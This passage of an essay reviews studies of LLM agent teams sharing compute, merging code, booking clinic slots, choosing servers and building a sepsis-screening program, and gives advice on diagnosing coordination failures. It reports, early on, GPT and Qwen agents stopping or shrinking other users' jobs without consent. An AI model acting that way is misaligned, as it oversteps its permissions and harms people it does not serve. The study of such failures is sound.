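Selfishness is a poor explanation for this inactivity. Any agent could cancel any job, so an agent that cared only about its own user could have stopped the others' jobs and finished its own. Inaction usually left its user with nothing. The system recorded who cancelled each job, so an agent might still have waited for another to make the unpopular cuts, as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT and Qwen agents did stop or shrink other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario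 without it.

The gap between the single agent and the team doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, because the single agent also reads every request and has nobody to coordinate with or leave the work to. Two extra teams would help separate these differences. In the first, each agent would read every request but still serve only its own user. In the second, each agent would read every request and serve everyone. The first team's gain over the ordinary team would measure the effect of information, and the second team's gain over the first would measure the effect of goals. Any remaining gap to the single agent would come from having several decision makers.

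### How much did the remedies leave for incentives to explain?

Paliskara and colleagues did not run those two teams, but they tried many remedies that left each agent working for one user. If conflicting goals had caused most of the shortfall, these remedies should have helped little.

In the token-budget setting, adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. This held for every version, including one where only the lead could change jobs and one where it only gave advice. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, the lead's team even beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. But part of that advantage comes from the instructions. The lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the single agent was told only "Do your best for everyone."

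The merging setting offers the closest thing to a separate test of goals. One remedy, a written charter, told the agents to treat the four changes as one release and land the most valuable set. Another told them the order in which the release manager wanted the changes. These are averages over the three scenarios, as a percentage of the best plan:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
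| Team | 81 | 78 |
| Team with the charter | 84 | 80 |
| Team told the order | 96 | 83 |
| Team told the order, and that the last change must stand down | 81 | 98 |
| Team told the order, with a lead who cuts the last change | 97 | 97 |
| Single agent | 92 | 93 |

The shared goal in the charter helped little, although the charter also included rules about ranking and timing. The order helped Opus a great deal, while Sonnet mainly needed to be told who should give way. There was no penalty for ignoring the order, so an agent whose change came last could still have served its user better by taking the testing machine out of turn. Similarly, in the four-player public goods game, a selfish player still gains the same 12 tokens by free riding if a plan isn't enforced. The agents followed the order anyway, which suggests that they had mostly lacked an agreed order and were not determined to win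 for their users.

Giving the team a lead was not enough by itself. In the hardest merging scenario, a lead without further guidance lowered the team's score from 65 to 38 percent for Opus and from 55 to 44 percent for Sonnet. The results for the successful remedies are also less certain than the basic comparison, because the remedies that used the release manager's order had only four or five runs per scenario.

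In the clinic, the failures hurt the agents' own users. To book an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the patient it displaced. Most of the urgent patients whom Opus agents failed to book in time got a later day because the agents did not take a routine patient's slot. An agent more focused on its own patient's interests would have served that patient better. Clearer booking instructions raised the success rate from 71 to 95 percent for Opus and from 65 to 92 percent for Sonnet. Both results are higher than those of the single agent, which did not get these instructions.

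The clinic scenarios also test the effect of missing information. In half of them, each patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the same facts arrive over several calls, some from relatives who reach a different agent. When the facts were scattered, the gap between the single agent and the team grew from 4 points to 36 for GPT-5.6-sol, but only from 12 points to 14 for Opus. The same kind of team can therefore do badly because of missing information with one model and for a different reason with another.

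Shared orders often went wrong because an agent hadn't read a message. In 94 to 99 percent of completed orders, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Some of these requests favored the other users. In one scenario, Darius asks for two cheap side dishes so that his colleagues can eat properly. Their agents have no selfish reason to ignore him.

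Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus then honored the request 73 percent of the time and Sonnet 62 percent. Rerunning the failures without the check gave 46 and 30 percent, so the check itself added only about 27 and 32 percentage points. Letting only a lead place the order made no difference.

Conflicting payoffs therefore probably explain only a small part of the shortfall in these scenarios. This conclusion depends on how accommodating everyone was. Rosa told her agent that Friday was fine, and Omar told his to drop as many jobs as necessary. The programmers' agents had instructions to land the most valuable set. In the token-budget setting, users also told their agents to go along with the lead, which settles part of any conflict in advance. Users who insist on their own jobs could create a real social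 dilemma with the same budget.

### Good information that sends everyone to the same place

A team can have the right facts and compatible incentives and still waste its resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A breaks down and later recovers, but the status report is two rounds out of date and still lists it as unavailable.

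The first obstacle was a lack of information. In one version, groups of GPT-6-Luna agents missed 61 percent of their deadlines. With a short added explanation that A could recover, they missed only 7 percent. A reminder of similar length that repeated the rules lowered the rate only to 52 percent, so the content of the explanation mattered.

The second obstacle appeared once agents had proof that A was working. The test of this stage starts with nine jobs and one round left. A can process six jobs and B can process two, so the group completes eight if seven agents choose A and two choose B. But four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to A, so the group completed only about six jobs and B sat nearly idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B.

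The agents' payoffs conflicted only slightly. Each was told to finish its own job, and with nine jobs for eight places, one had to fail. But the best arrangement for the group is also a Nash equilibrium. With seven agents at A and two at B, an agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7, and switching to B would lower this to 2/3. An agent at B is certain to succeed, and switching to A would lower its chance to 3/4. When all nine choose A, each succeeds with probability 2/3, and any one of them could make its success certain by switching to B. Some agents would have switched out of self-interest if they had known what the others were doing.

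Each agent saw the same prompt and had no way to tell whether it should be one of the two. If all nine choose A independently with the same probability, the group completes at most 7.4 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is about 74 percent. Telling Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents were competing didn't solve the problem, because every agent was told the same thing.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the other each got a different one. Across the experiment, both conditions used exactly the same prompts equally often. The groups completed these numbers of jobs on average:

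| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose B two thirds of the time when the number was higher. A group therefore split between the servers when its agents had different numbers, but most of the group went to B together when they shared a high number. The total share of requests that went to A was almost the same whether the numbers were different or shared, and the payoffs did not change, which is strong evidence of a coordination failure.

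The remedy did not work for every model. Haiku agents chose A whatever their number, and Luna improved only slightly. Haiku agents did split up when an explicit rule assigned low numbers to B and all others to A. Even then, some capacity went unused because chance determined how many agents drew low numbers. A dispatcher who assigned each job could have gotten all eight done every time.

### When the whole result is nobody's job

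*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams whose agents all had the same goals. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both on this data. A single agent did the same task for comparison.

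Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 for two other models. Missing more cases goes with lower treatment costs, so a lower safety score isn't the same as lower group welfare. The study measures whether teams make the same trade-off between safety and treatment costs as a single agent.

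Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams often did their own part and never ran the complete program. Unlike Holmstrom's workers, who skip a check to save themselves the effort, these agents had no separate payoff to protect. They may simply have followed their instructions literally.

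Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Among runs with similar testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points, so these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, they accounted for 16 percent, which could be due to chance. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not assign them, so even the 84 percent is not a measured causal effect. The model that labeled the transcripts also had each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels.

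The researchers did assign the remedies at random, which makes that evidence stronger. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having them review each other's work. On the recommender, naming a lead raised the score by less than 2 points, and adding the specification brought the gain to about 9, compared with a gap of 12.

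### What to test before changing the payoffs

A designer can start on paper by working out the best plan for the group and checking whether any agent would gain by leaving it while the others stick to it. No agent would gain in the server example, so there is no temptation for a fine or bonus to remove. In the public goods game, every player would gain by leaving, and better information won't change that. The designer should also check whether the failure does any harm. If all nine agents crowd onto server A, two places are wasted if only one round remains, but none are if there is time for a second round.

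The next test is to give a single agent all the facts and requests. If it fails too, the task may be too hard or the instructions unclear. If it succeeds, the designer can test giving the team all the facts, then a plan without penalties, then a named agent in charge, both separately and in combination. Each test needs the same wording wherever possible. It also needs reruns of the unchanged setup for comparison, because nearly half of the failed Opus orders came out right on a second try. Logs can narrow the search by showing whether an agent sent a fact, whether the recipient read it before acting, and whether the recipient then used it.

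If the group still does badly, the designer can tell every agent to maximize the group's total and change nothing else. A large improvement would be good evidence that the agents' original goals were in conflict, and would justify trying a contract, a fine or shared rewards. If the group doesn't improve, new payoffs are unlikely to help.

A team that passes these tests may still have conflicting incentives, because obliging agents can follow a plan that works against their own users. The designer should repeat the test with at least one user who refuses to give way. If the plan then fails, it needs enforcement.
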